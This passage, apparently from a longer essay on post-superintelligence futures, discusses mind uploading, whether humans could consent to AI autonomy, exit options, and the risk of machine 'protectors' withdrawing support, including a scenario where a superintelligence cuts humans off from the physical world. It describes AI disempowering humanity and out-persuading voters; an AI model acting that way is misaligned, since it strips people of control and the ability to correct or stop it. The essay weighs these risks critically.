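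One of his readers had no more interest in an approximate copy than in a twin, because the copy might not continue the reader's own first-person experience. The same doubt applies to the people in Tipler's resurrection. But a good enough copy could carry on a person's friendships, work and religion even if the person had not survived. Uploading is therefore more likely to preserve parts of a culture than to preserve its members.

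### Consent, exits and broken promises

*The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* distinguishes between peaceful and violent disempowerment, and most people would think worse of machines that conquered the Earth than of machines that voters had given it to. But real consent would be hard to get. The protector god could not ask for it without revealing itself, and an AI far more persuasive than any human might win a majority for almost anything. Voters also could not consent for their great-grandchildren, who would grow up under an arrangement they had never accepted and could not change.

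Those later generations would benefit more from being able to leave than from their ancestors' vote. In Moravec's garden Earth, anyone willing to become a robot in space could leave. This option keeps a larger future open to individuals, even if humanity as a whole has no say in it. Its value depends on the resources that come with it, because someone who joined the machines with very little would remain a minor figure among them. Exits can also destroy ways of life, as when villages die out because all the young people leave.

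Whether the machines could withdraw their protection matters even to those who care only about lives. If the chance that they withdrew it were only one in a million each year, people would almost certainly not last the billion years that the Earth stays habitable. Human governments have been far less safe than that, so a protector might still be the safer choice for a long time, but people who govern themselves can respond to a danger when they see it.

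Protection would be harder to withdraw if several independent groups of machines had promised it, or if people controlled their own food and energy. In Nesov's version, people could lack both safeguards. He suggests that the superintelligence might give them no direct access to the physical world, to make sure they could do no harm. They could not then repair the computers that kept them alive, or stop anyone from switching those computers off.
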